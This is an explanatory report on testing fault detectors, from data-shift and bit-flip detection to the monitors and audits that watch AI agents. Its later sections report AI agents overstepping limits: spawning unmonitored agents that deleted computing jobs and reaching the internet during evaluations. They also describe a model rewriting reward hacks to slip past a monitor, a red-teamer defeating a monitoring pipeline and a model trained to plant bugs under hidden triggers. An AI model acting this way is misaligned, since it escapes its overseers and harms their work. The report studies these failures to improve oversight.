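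Tests can themselves stop alerts from reaching people. Teams often mute alerts during planned work to spare their colleagues, and somebody has to remember to switch them back on. In another of Butow's cases, an outside monitoring supplier fell behind in processing its customers' data and temporarily disabled its missing-data alerts to prevent false alarms. The incident took an hour to resolve, and those alerts would not have warned a customer whose monitoring agents really stopped during that time. Setting mutes to expire automatically, then sending a test alert, guards against leaving alerts muted by mistake.

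## Planted faults in machine-learning data, models and hardware

Faults are harder to define in a machine-learning model than in a service that handles calls. An engineer who makes 10% of bookmark calls fail knows that she has planted a fault, because those calls should succeed. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit examples, and nobody specifies what each weight should be. A healthy model also makes some mistakes. If a model reads about 98% of handwritten digits correctly, one misread 7 doesn't show that anything has broken. Training also involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so two models trained by the same program on the same data will misread different digits.

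A fault can be defined as a departure from something an engineer can specify. The incoming data may differ from the data the model was trained on, the training program may differ from what its programmers intended, or a processor may calculate incorrectly. An experimenter can plant any of these faults. A detector for data or model faults usually has to test whether a whole set of results has changed by more than chance would explain, while a detector for hardware faults can check a single result, because each calculation has a right answer.

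### Incidents that people noticed first

Ordinary monitors seem to be worse at catching problems in services built on generative-AI models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents recorded from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative-AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with those in its other cloud services.

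| | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor-reported incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to limit the damage (arbitrary units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The second row, labelled "false alarm rate" in the study, is the share of alarms that were false. It doesn't show how often the monitors fire when nothing is wrong.

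Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Almost half of the generative-AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. One monitor in the study fires when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but such a rule can't detect a model that returns nonsense if the calls themselves succeed. The researchers attribute the false alarms mainly to over-sensitive monitor settings.

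They also examined a set of serious incidents. In 14.5% of these, the service returned an answer without an error, but the answer was bad, or a content filter had let through harmful material or blocked something harmless. Users often reported these incidents. But bad answers probably don't explain the whole gap. If the serious incidents are typical of the rest, bad answers would account for well under half of the 38.3%, even if people had reported every one. The newness of the services and the small variety of monitors presumably matter too.

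The 38.3% is not a miss rate, because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed and because a customer may sometimes have complained just before a monitor would have fired. All the data come from one company, and its services and monitors may have changed since early 2024.

### Planting known changes in data

The simplest detectors for data are rules about single values. A model that forecasts electricity demand might have a check that rejects any outdoor temperature below −50 or above 60 degrees Celsius. A tester can plant a common mistake by supplying the readings in Fahrenheit. In July, 25 degrees becomes 77, which the check rejects. In January, 5 degrees becomes 41, which the check accepts, and the model forecasts demand as if there were a heatwave. A tester who tried this only in summer would overestimate how reliably the check catches the mistake.

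Other detectors compare whole datasets to find dataset shift, a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. To test such a detector, an experimenter takes two similar datasets, alters one by a known amount and checks whether the detector detects the difference.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, did this with two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object and animal). They planted several kinds of shift:

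- They added random noise at three strengths.
- They rotated, moved and enlarged images by small, medium or large amounts.
- They made adversarial images, with slight changes calculated to fool a model.
- They removed some or all of the images of one class, such as the zeros.

They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the set, except where they removed images. They gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 images at a time.

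The most successful detector used a classifier already trained to recognise the images. For each image, the classifier produces ten scores, one for each class. For each score, the detector measures the largest gap between its cumulative distribution in the clean images and its cumulative distribution in the new ones. Because any of the ten comparisons could produce a false alarm, the detector raises an alarm only if at least one gap is so large that chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below about 5%.

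| Planted shift | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, movement and enlargement | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial images | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| One class partly or wholly removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |

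Each percentage seems to come from 30 trials (two collections, three shares of the data and five random splits), so many of them could be wrong by 15 points or more. Even so, detection clearly depends on how much data the detector has, and the time needed to collect that data adds to detection latency. A clinic that takes 100 scans a day would need ten days to collect 1,000, and with only the first day's scans, the detector would have a one in three chance of missing the medium rotation.

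Detection also depends on how much of the data has changed. With 1,000 images, the detector caught 84% of the shifts when they affected the whole set and 54% when they affected only a tenth of it. Replacing all of a hospital's scanners is therefore easier to detect than a fault in one scanner out of ten, although the fault may be more dangerous to patients.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

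A detector can correctly flag a change in the data that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of images of 100 objects photographed from all sides. They trained the classifier on views from one half of the circle around each object and used views from the other half as the new data. The detectors flagged the difference, but the classifier recognised the objects as well as before.

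They also found a shift that nobody had planted, between the standard training and test images of MNIST, which were supposedly divided at random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and better centred. This difference had no important effect on the classifier, but an experimenter who had used the standard division as a fault-free control would have counted a correct detection as a false alarm.

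Whether an alarm about a harmless shift counts as false depends on the detector's purpose, as it does for an alert about a lost spare server. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second model to tell old images from new ones, then having a person label the images it is most confident are new. If the original classifier does badly on those images, the shift is probably harmful. This requires labelling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample.

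A harmful change can also leave a model's inputs and scores looking normal. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay. Interest rates rise, and applicants who look exactly like last year's start to default twice as often. The applications haven't changed, so the model's scores haven't either, and a detector that compares applications or scores would miss the problem. An experimenter could plant this fault by altering the repayment records and leaving the applications alone. The detector's coverage would be zero however many applications it examined. Only the repayments would reveal the fault, and they take months or years to arrive.

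### Mutating neural networks

Drift detectors monitor a model in use, but before release the main detector is a test set, examples with known answers that the model didn't see in training. Researchers have adapted mutation testing to check whether a test set would reveal a flawed neural network. *DeepMutation* (2018) described two ways to make the mutants. One is to alter the training data or the training program, for example by mislabeling some images, and then train a network. The other is to alter a trained network, for example by adding noise to its weights.

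Under DeepMutation's standard definition, a test set kills a mutant if it contains at least one example that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong. This criterion is far too easy to meet. If the original were retrained with no changes, and both versions misread 200 of 10,000 digits, they would almost certainly not misread the same 200, so the test set would "kill" the retrained network.

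Jahangirova and Tonella therefore proposed a statistical definition in 2020, which DeepCrime, a tool published the following year, adopted. The experimenter trains the original network many times and the mutant many times, and measures the accuracy of each on the test set. The tests kill the mutant if the difference in average accuracy is both unlikely to be due to chance and large enough to matter. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, apply the definition with these thresholds:

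p < 0.05 and d ≥ 0.2

Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mutation had no effect, and d is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation across training runs.

For example, the original might average 98.0% and the mutant 97.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for each. An experimenter who trained each once would see the mutant score higher about 24% of the time. Training each 20 times, for a total of 40 runs instead of two, gives a d of 1 and a p of about 0.003, so the test set kills the mutant.

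DeepCrime also improved the choice of faults. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), its designers drew 24 mutation operators from 793 real faults. Some operators have adjustable strength. For example, DeepCrime can delete from 0% to 99% of the training data, and *DeepMetis* (2021) describes how it tries the midpoint, 49.5%, while searching for settings at which the tests can kill the mutant. These settings give more information than a kill alone, because a test set that detects the loss of 10% of the training data is more sensitive than one that detects only the loss of half.

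Under the statistical definition, adding tests can turn a killed mutant back into a surviving one, which cannot happen in ordinary software. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST with 20 original networks and 20 mutants. A test set of 800 images killed the mutant, but the same set enlarged to 900 did not. If both kinds of network get the added images right, or both get them wrong, the difference in accuracy shrinks and may no longer pass the thresholds.

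Kim and colleagues propose judging each image separately. If 17 of the 20 originals and 11 of the 20 mutants classify an image correctly, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082). If 18 originals classify it correctly, chance is a less likely explanation (p = 0.031), and the image kills the mutant. One such image is enough, so adding more images can never undo a kill.

But the proposal may bring back the earlier problem, because every image adds another chance of a false kill. Suppose healthy networks disagree about 200 images, and each image has a 2% chance of passing the threshold by luck. If the images behave independently, a mutant identical to the original would be killed 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues allow users to require more than one killing image, which would help, but they have not yet tested the new definition experimentally.

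### Which part is the program?

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that much of this work is not mutation testing. In ordinary mutation testing, the tester changes the program but not the tests. They compare training a model to programming in which the tests are written first. The training data are the tests, the training algorithm is the programmer, and the finished model is the program, which the algorithm revises until enough tests pass. On this view, a researcher who mislabels training images has changed the tests. If the resulting model is worse, the experiment shows that good data make better models than bad data.

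By the same reasoning, a researcher who alters a trained network is changing the program. But many of these changes are unrealistic, because training software follows fixed procedures and won't duplicate a layer unprompted. The training code that a data scientist writes could be seen as either the program or a specification from which the training software produces the program.

Panichella and Liem also doubt that the two hypotheses behind mutation testing apply to machine learning. The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that the program is nearly correct, but nobody can say how close a trained network is to being correct. A perfect score on the training data is a bad sign, since it suggests that the network has memorised them. The coupling effect assumes that testers can tell simple faults from complex ones, but retraining a network may change its weights a great deal, while altering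 one pixel in one training image may have no noticeable effect. Some of the most serious mistakes, such as using a dataset of unrepresentative people, aren't small changes either, because no single record is wrong.

The first objection is much weaker if researchers state what they are testing. If the system is the whole training process, including the data, and the detector is the separate test set, then a wrong label is a fault, the distorted weights are an error, and a misread digit is a failure. The tester changes the system and leaves the detector alone, as in any other injection experiment. Panichella and Liem themselves ask researchers to be explicit about what they are testing. DeepCrime's use of real faults also partly answers the complaint about realism.

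The doubts about the hypotheses are harder to answer. A high mutation score shows that a test set detects when certain mistakes make a network worse, but not that the original network is good or that the test set would reveal a mistake that was there from the start.

The more realistic mutants are currently much slower to produce. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, cite a comparison on a small digit-reading network in which altering trained networks took less than 49 minutes and DeepCrime took more than 123 hours. They also report that in their earlier study, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), DeepCrime's mutants behaved more like real faults than those of DeepMutation++, a tool that alters trained networks.

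TensorMutation is meant to produce realistic mutants without retraining. Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,252 pairs of networks, each an original and a mutant made with one of DeepCrime's operators. They trained another network on these pairs to predict how a given mistake would have changed the weights, so that they could apply the change directly. On 12 real faults, the resulting mutants resembled the faults significantly more closely than DeepMutation++'s did.

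But they were not significantly better than random changes of the same size. With only 12 faults, a real advantage could have gone undetected, so it is unclear whether predicting the direction of the change helps or whether only its size matters. More faults would help, but they are hard to get. Ahmed and colleagues cite one group that could reproduce only 54% of the faults in existing collections, and another that could reproduce about 3% of the machine-learning bugs it investigated on public websites. All the networks in the study were also of a simple kind and far smaller than the models behind chatbots.

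### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor computes a wrong result and gives no sign of it. Error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when stored data have changed, protect memory but not calculations. The causes include manufacturing defects, ageing and occasionally radiation. Companies train large language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, so even rare faults occur. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) report in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that Google's Gemini models suffered disruptions of this kind about every one to two weeks, and that Meta counted six in a 54-day run.

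The older fault model of flipped bits applies to machine-learning hardware almost unchanged. Multiplying two numbers has one right answer, even though nobody can specify what a language model's weights should be, so an engineer can check a calculation by repeating it and comparing the results.

The effect of a flip depends on which bit flips. These models mostly use a 16-bit format in which one bit gives a number's sign, eight give its exponent (its rough size) and seven give its remaining digits. A flip among the last seven changes the number by at most half its value. Turning an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, up to 2¹²⁸ for the highest bit.

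Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small language models on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss, or how badly the model predicts text. Faults did far more damage in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, than in the forward pass, which makes the predictions.

Their detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight adjustments and repeats the training step when it finds one. They tested it by injecting a fault about once every 100 steps, at the points where faults did the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, had a loss of 3.26 without faults, 3.34 with faults, and 3.26 with faults and the detector running. The detector slowed training by about 1% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs at the chosen setting.

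Altenbernd and colleagues also measured the share of planted faults that the detector caught. More sensitive settings raised that share but made the computer repeat more steps unnecessarily. Many of the planted faults had no visible effect on training, so missing one doesn't always matter. The recovery in the loss is good evidence that the detector catches most of the harmful faults they planted. But they kept the fault switched off while the computer repeated a step, and a real intermittent fault might recur then.

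Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, do give detection rates. They trained two models, with the designs of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on six GPUs and corrupted between 10 and 100,000 numbers at a time, flipping four random bits in each. They used two detectors in the forward pass:

- The first repeats one part of the calculation, the part that prepares the model to decide which earlier words are relevant to each word, and checks that both results are identical.
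- The second measures how much the numbers grow as they pass through selected layers and compares each GPU with the other five.

The table shows how many of the 403 faults planted in each model's forward pass set off at least one detector.

| Numbers corrupted at once | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |

The detectors raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. In a smaller trial on Llama, a more sensitive setting let the second detector catch all 48 of the 10-number faults, compared with 17 at the chosen setting, but it also raised false alarms on 16.5% of fault-free steps. Each false alarm means repeating a step, so training would take roughly a sixth longer. On Qwen, the more sensitive setting produced more false alarms and no more detections.

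Whether the detectors caught a fault depended partly on where it was planted. The first detector caught every fault in the part of the calculation that it repeats. Just after that part, the model calculates the attention weights, which set how much each earlier word counts. The detectors missed 45 faults there when 10 numbers were wrong, and 45 when 100,000 were. In most other places, larger faults were easier to catch. A single coverage figure therefore depends on how many faults the experimenter plants in each place, and nobody knows how real faults are distributed among those places.

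Xia and colleagues chose what to repeat based on their earlier experiment comparing the effects of faults in different places. Faults in most of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the part they chose to repeat barely moved the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. An engineer who watches the loss for sudden jumps would therefore tend to catch the least harmful faults.

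The detectors missed more than half of the smallest faults, but the protected models still ended up almost as good as models trained without faults. Much of this was due to a third measure, which temporarily multiplies the numbers in the backward pass by 2¹⁵ and does not detect faults. The scaling leaves more of the numbers' exponent bits at 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it, and a number that is wrongly small does little harm. This measure alone removed about 98% of the damage to Llama's final loss when 10 numbers were corrupted, but with 100,000 it failed on its own and the model also needed the detectors.

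Real defects can behave differently from random bit flips. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes defective GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Many of the defects appeared only as the processors aged, and they depended so heavily on the data that a GPU could pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training data. ByteDance's diagnostic system therefore replays the exact work and data that led to the problem. The company used it to handle 40 incidents.

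A detector that repeats a calculation on the same GPU can miss such defects. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault is momentary and won't spoil both results in the same way. But a processor that always gets a certain multiplication wrong would give the same wrong answer twice, so the results would match and the detector would miss the error. In the MARS experiments, a similar error went undetected, and the suspected cause was a short circuit that lasted through both runs of a task. Repeating the calculation on a different GPU would expose the defect, but the computer would have to copy the data across first.

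## Testing the monitors that watch AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and start other programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. It can delete the wrong data or sabotage a project even when its processor gets every calculation right, so repeating the calculations won't expose the problem. Finding it requires reading what the agent did and judging whether it was acceptable. AI companies now give agents so much of their own work that people can read only a small part of the record. The companies leave most of the reading to other language models, called monitors.

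Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how its system worked in April 2026:

1. Monitoring. Monitor models read transcripts, which record an agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning, and flag anything suspicious. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote. A fuller monitor also reads the material the agent received.
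2. Filtering. Further software discards about 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, mainly to remove common kinds of false alarm. It summarises the rest and picks out the most worrying.
3. Review. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and escalate any that need investigation.

This is offline monitoring, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. It can't prevent an action, but it may reveal one in time to undo the damage.

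The filters are necessary because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the others, producing 95 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms. At 50 a week, the researchers would need almost four years to read all the flagged transcripts. If the filters discard 95% of these, about 505 remain, which would take about ten weeks to read. Whether the system works then depends on how many of the 95 correct flags are among the 505.

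Detection also depends on how much the monitors read. Anthropic's monitors read all the reasoning from the most common agent programs, but only a fraction of a percent of some other traffic. The fuller monitor samples a quarter of the steps in which a common agent program takes an action. Most transcripts contain many steps, so it usually samples at least one of these actions. If an agent takes ten actions, the chance is 94%.

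A monitor can't flag a transcript it never receives. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's next report, describes an agent that Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. This agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletions. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

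### Three kinds of planted misconduct

The quickest way to test a monitor is with a synthetic transcript, a made-up record of an agent misbehaving. A person writes it or has a language model play a badly behaved agent. In fault-tolerant computing terms, this is error injection, because the transcript shows the effects of a bad disposition without requiring an agent that has one. An experimenter can make hundreds of these transcripts, but they will contain only the kinds of misconduct the writer thought of.

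Researchers can also plant the fault in the model itself. They train the model to have a known bad behaviour, run it on tasks, and give its transcripts to the monitor. The misconduct comes from the model's own weights, as it would if training had gone wrong by accident. But the monitor can detect the flaw only when it shows up in the model's behaviour, and deliberate training may produce a cruder flaw than an accident would.

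The experimenter can also replay an incident by running the monitor on the transcript of an agent's real misconduct. Replayed incidents are realistic, but there are few of them, and they include only misconduct that was detected. If the same monitor originally flagged the incident, replaying it proves very little.

### How often the monitors flagged it

Anthropic used all three kinds. Its reasoning-only monitor flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning traces, each a single piece of an agent's reasoning about high-stakes work such as infrastructure or safety research. It also flagged all three of the models with planted flaws that Anthropic tested. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to pursue a secret side task, it flagged 96% of the conversations that Anthropic had selected for their stealth.

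The 72% is a rate per trace, and an agent usually produces many traces during a job. If the monitor's chances of flagging each trace are independent, it flags at least one 92% of the time when misconduct shows in two traces, and 98% of the time when it shows in three. The chances probably aren't independent, since a monitor that misses misconduct in one trace may miss it in a similar trace for the same reason. Still, the models with planted flaws almost always set off several flags.

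Testers can also disagree about what the monitor should have flagged. In some of the synthetic traces, the model considers a harmful action and decides against it. These traces lead to no harm, so an engineer who wanted only to prevent damage might leave them out when calculating the monitor's detection rate. Anthropic wants its monitor to flag the clear cases, because they show what the model is inclined to consider.

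Anthropic tested two versions of the fuller monitor. The earlier one gave its verdict directly, and the later one reasons in writing first.

| Material | Earlier version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal exercise to test the monitors | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
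| SHADE-Arena side tasks, with the agent reasoning at length | 94% | 97% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

Part of the improvement from 92% to 100% may come from the later version flagging more of everything. It flags more than three times as much ordinary traffic (last row), and most of those flags are presumably false. The public report doesn't give the number of synthetic transcripts, so a reader can't calculate how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

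The later version did slightly worse on the seven internal transcripts, which come closest to replayed incidents. Seven transcripts are far too few to show a real decline, since the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 7 runs from 29% to 96%. But a monitor can catch all the invented misconduct and still miss two of the seven cases that Anthropic picked from its own records.

These percentages don't cover agents that try to defeat the monitor. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline. Both versions of the pipeline caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the pipeline's weak points competently without being told about them. If that is right, the ordinary detection rates are the relevant ones for now, but this depends on the models' knowledge and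 abilities rather than on the quality of the monitors.

Anthropic tested the effect of harder planted faults more systematically on a different detector, a monitor that checks for reward hacks during training. Reward hacks are ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. Researchers ran a key component of the monitor on realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem.

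The researchers then took transcripts that the component reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severe level. Anthropic considers the second trial unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor and they never receive such feedback. Together, the two trials show how quickly the detection rate falls as the planted faults become harder to detect.

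### What the filters keep

A flag is useful only if the filters don't discard it. To test whether they would, Anthropic mixed the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day's ordinary traffic. The pipeline's second stage surfaced four of them.

The exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 5 is about 28% to 99%. This rules out a filter that discards nearly everything important, but the filter could still be losing two thirds of the serious cases or hardly any. Measuring a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points would take roughly 250 transcripts.

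It is also unclear whether the monitor or the filters lost the missing one. The earlier version of the monitor had flagged only four of the five. If Anthropic ran the test with that version, the filters may have kept everything they received. If it used the later version, which flagged all five, the filters discarded one. Either way, 80% reached a researcher, but the monitor would need repair in the first case and the filters in the second.

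Anthropic also says that it regularly updates the filters without measuring the effect on recall, the share of real misconduct that they keep. The result of 4 out of 5 therefore applies to only one version of the filters, and a later version might do better or worse. The test would be fairly easy to repeat because, like a test of an alert rule, it could run automatically on stored transcripts whenever somebody edits a filter. Engineers would need to keep adding new transcripts to the stored set, or they might end up with filters that catch those particular transcripts and little else.

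During Mythos Preview's internal deployment, the pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions, as well as cases of dishonesty that nobody had found by other means. But it failed to surface two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, even though the monitor had flagged both. Anthropic says this is because the filters concentrate on behaviour that might lead to catastrophe. The filters may therefore have worked as intended, although Anthropic says it would have liked to see these incidents.

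By August, Anthropic had moved the fuller monitor to a newer model, and researchers still read about 50 transcripts a week. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi judges that month's test results mostly excellent for the monitors but much less so for the filters. According to the post, the filters cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests they also dropped most of the transcripts they should have kept.

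That could still be a reasonable trade. In the example of a million transcripts, a filter that removes 95% of flags and keeps 80% of the correct ones leaves 505 flags, of which 76 are real cases. A team that can read 50 a week needs ten weeks to read them all. A filter that cuts false alarms by a factor of 185 and keeps half of the correct flags leaves 101, of which about 47 are real cases, and the team can read those in two weeks. With the stricter filter, the team finds fewer real cases but finds them much sooner.

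thezvi points out that it matters whether the losses are random. Misconduct that recurs will eventually reach a researcher if the filters lose cases at random, but not if they always lose that kind.

Anthropic also relies on the argument that a model that attempted something seriously harmful would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Anthropic calculates that if a model has many opportunities and takes each with the same small probability, there is at least a 63% chance that it makes either no attempt or more than one, whatever that probability is.

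The calculation is correct, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. At that probability the model makes one attempt on average, with about a 37% chance of making none, a 37% chance of making exactly one and a 26% chance of making more than one. So when it makes any attempt, it makes only one 58% of the time. Recurrence becomes likely only if the average is higher. With an average of three attempts, a model that makes any attempt makes more than one 84% of the time.

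### Testing for false alarms with matched pairs

Tests with planted misconduct can't measure how often a monitor flags innocent work. Anthropic's 1% flag rate on ordinary traffic is a rough estimate, but nobody has checked all of that traffic, so some of the flags may be correct.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, deal with this by pairing each example of misbehaviour with a harmless answer to the same request. They collected 1,505 pairs and calculated each monitor's miss rate, the share of misbehaviour examples that it failed to flag, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flagged.

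The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour. In the first, the model violates a safety rule, for example by writing insecure code when a secure version would do the same job. In the second, a hint in the request sways the model towards a wrong answer. In the third, the model exploits a loophole, for example by inventing academic references after learning that nobody will check them. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so a monitor can't succeed just by treating certain topics as suspicious.

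The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors. For most, fewer misses came with more false alarms. The 10 open-source models had consistently higher miss rates than the 12 proprietary ones. Anthropic's two versions showed the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, as the one that caught more of the synthetic transcripts also flagged more ordinary traffic.

The pairs may be easier to judge than real transcripts. For the loophole cases, the researchers kept an example only if two experts agreed that it was misbehaviour, which removes the doubtful cases that a monitor would meet in practice. In the pairs about misleading hints, only the misbehaving half gives the wrong answer, so a monitor that is good at mathematics could sometimes tell the two apart by solving the problem, without detecting the hint's influence.

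Yang and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model by training it on 153,581 examples of fairly obvious misbehaviour. It got better mainly at detecting similar misbehaviour and didn't reliably improve on subtler kinds. A company that trains its monitor on synthetic transcripts and tests it on similar ones could therefore get an excellent score that predicts little about how well the monitor detects other kinds of misbehaviour.

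### Audits of models with planted flaws

Monitors read an agent's real work. Before deploying a model, a company may also audit it by having people or automated investigators question it and place it in test situations. Researchers can test an audit by giving the auditors a model with a planted flaw, as Anthropic has done several times.

| Models with planted flaws | Who investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
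| One Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | People | Found the flaw and its cause |
| Ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to behave oddly | An automated investigator alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four variants of Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | An automated audit and a brief manual review | Found all 4 |
| Three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic | A person with an automated investigator | Found all 3 |
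| One model trained to put bugs in code under particular conditions | Anthropic's alignment audit | Did not find it |

The successes vary in difficulty. The Haiku exercise was the only one in which the researchers worked extensively to make the flaw hard to discover. They trained the Sonnet 4.5 variants to do harm but not to conceal it. The automated investigator missed three of these variants. One of them did poor research on purpose, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

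Two of the exercises had controls. With the Sonnet 4.5 variants, the investigators also received two harmless models and flagged neither. With the Sonnet 4 variants, the manual reviewers found some worrying behaviour in all four comparison models, though less than in the flawed ones. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to how it trained the comparison models. An auditor who knew nothing about the experiment might reasonably have called them flawed, and it would be hard to say whether that was a false alarm.

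The audit that failed is the most informative of the five. The model misbehaved only under conditions that could plausibly arise in real use but did not occur in the audit, so the fault stayed dormant.

Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitor detected the data that had produced the flaw. An audit can look for problems before anyone relies on the model, but it covers only the situations the auditors create. Monitors cover every situation that arises in real work, provided they receive the transcripts, but they can respond only after the agent has acted.

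Anthropic points out that a flaw like this one would cause no harm in its current internal use, because that use doesn't trigger it. But a new tool or a new way of running agents could suddenly trigger the flaw, and people relying on the earlier audit would have no warning.

### What outsiders would need to know

AI companies publish only some of these figures. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about their monitoring.

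OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence because employees may notice only the obvious cases. As with Mills's estimate of bugs, the result applies to unreported misconduct only if that misconduct is no harder to detect than the cases employees flagged.

GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks survive the filters. The April report includes one such result, 4 out of 5, but the sample is too small to address the criticism.

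GovAI makes five recommendations, and each corresponds to something that engineers in older fields already measure.

| What GovAI wants companies to do | Older concept |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment | Monitored share |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Detection coverage, measured through the filters |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | The human links of the alert chain |
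| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Detection latency |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to real ones | Representativeness |

The list leaves out the false alarm rate, and a company can improve the second figure by accepting more false alarms. It also leaves out the number of trials. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 80% means 4 out of 5 or 400 out of 500.

The first three recommendations would let an outsider estimate how often misconduct leads to action. As with the alert chain, the probabilities multiply. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 92% of the misconduct it reads, the filters keep 80% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see:

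0.90 × 0.92 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.60

About 40% of misconduct would lead to no action, although no single stage looks bad. The 60% isn't an estimate for any real company, because the 92% and 80% are Anthropic's April figures from different sets of transcripts, and the other two figures are invented.

The company in this example would learn more by testing its filters on a few hundred transcripts than by testing its monitor on thousands more. Raising the monitor's rate from 92% to 100% would raise the result only to 65%. But with only five transcripts to go on, the filters' true rate could be anywhere between 28% and 99%, which means the result could be anywhere between 21% and 74%.

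The reviewers also need testing, which takes longer because they have to read the transcripts. If five of the 50 transcripts they read each week were synthetic, a year would provide 260 trials.

Detection can take months when nobody is monitoring the activity. In July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity evaluations, in which models attack computers that are supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident Anthropic had reported by then dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. The review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

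Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and described three incidents. In August it found that it had missed other transcripts in which Claude had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

These delays came from a gap in coverage rather than a slow monitor. The April report had already said that the offline monitoring didn't cover most evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

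After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched a much wider collection of about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again. This was in effect a replay test, and a useful check on the search. But a search that finds all four could still have a miss rate of up to 53%, and these four may have been easier to find than any that remain.

### Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

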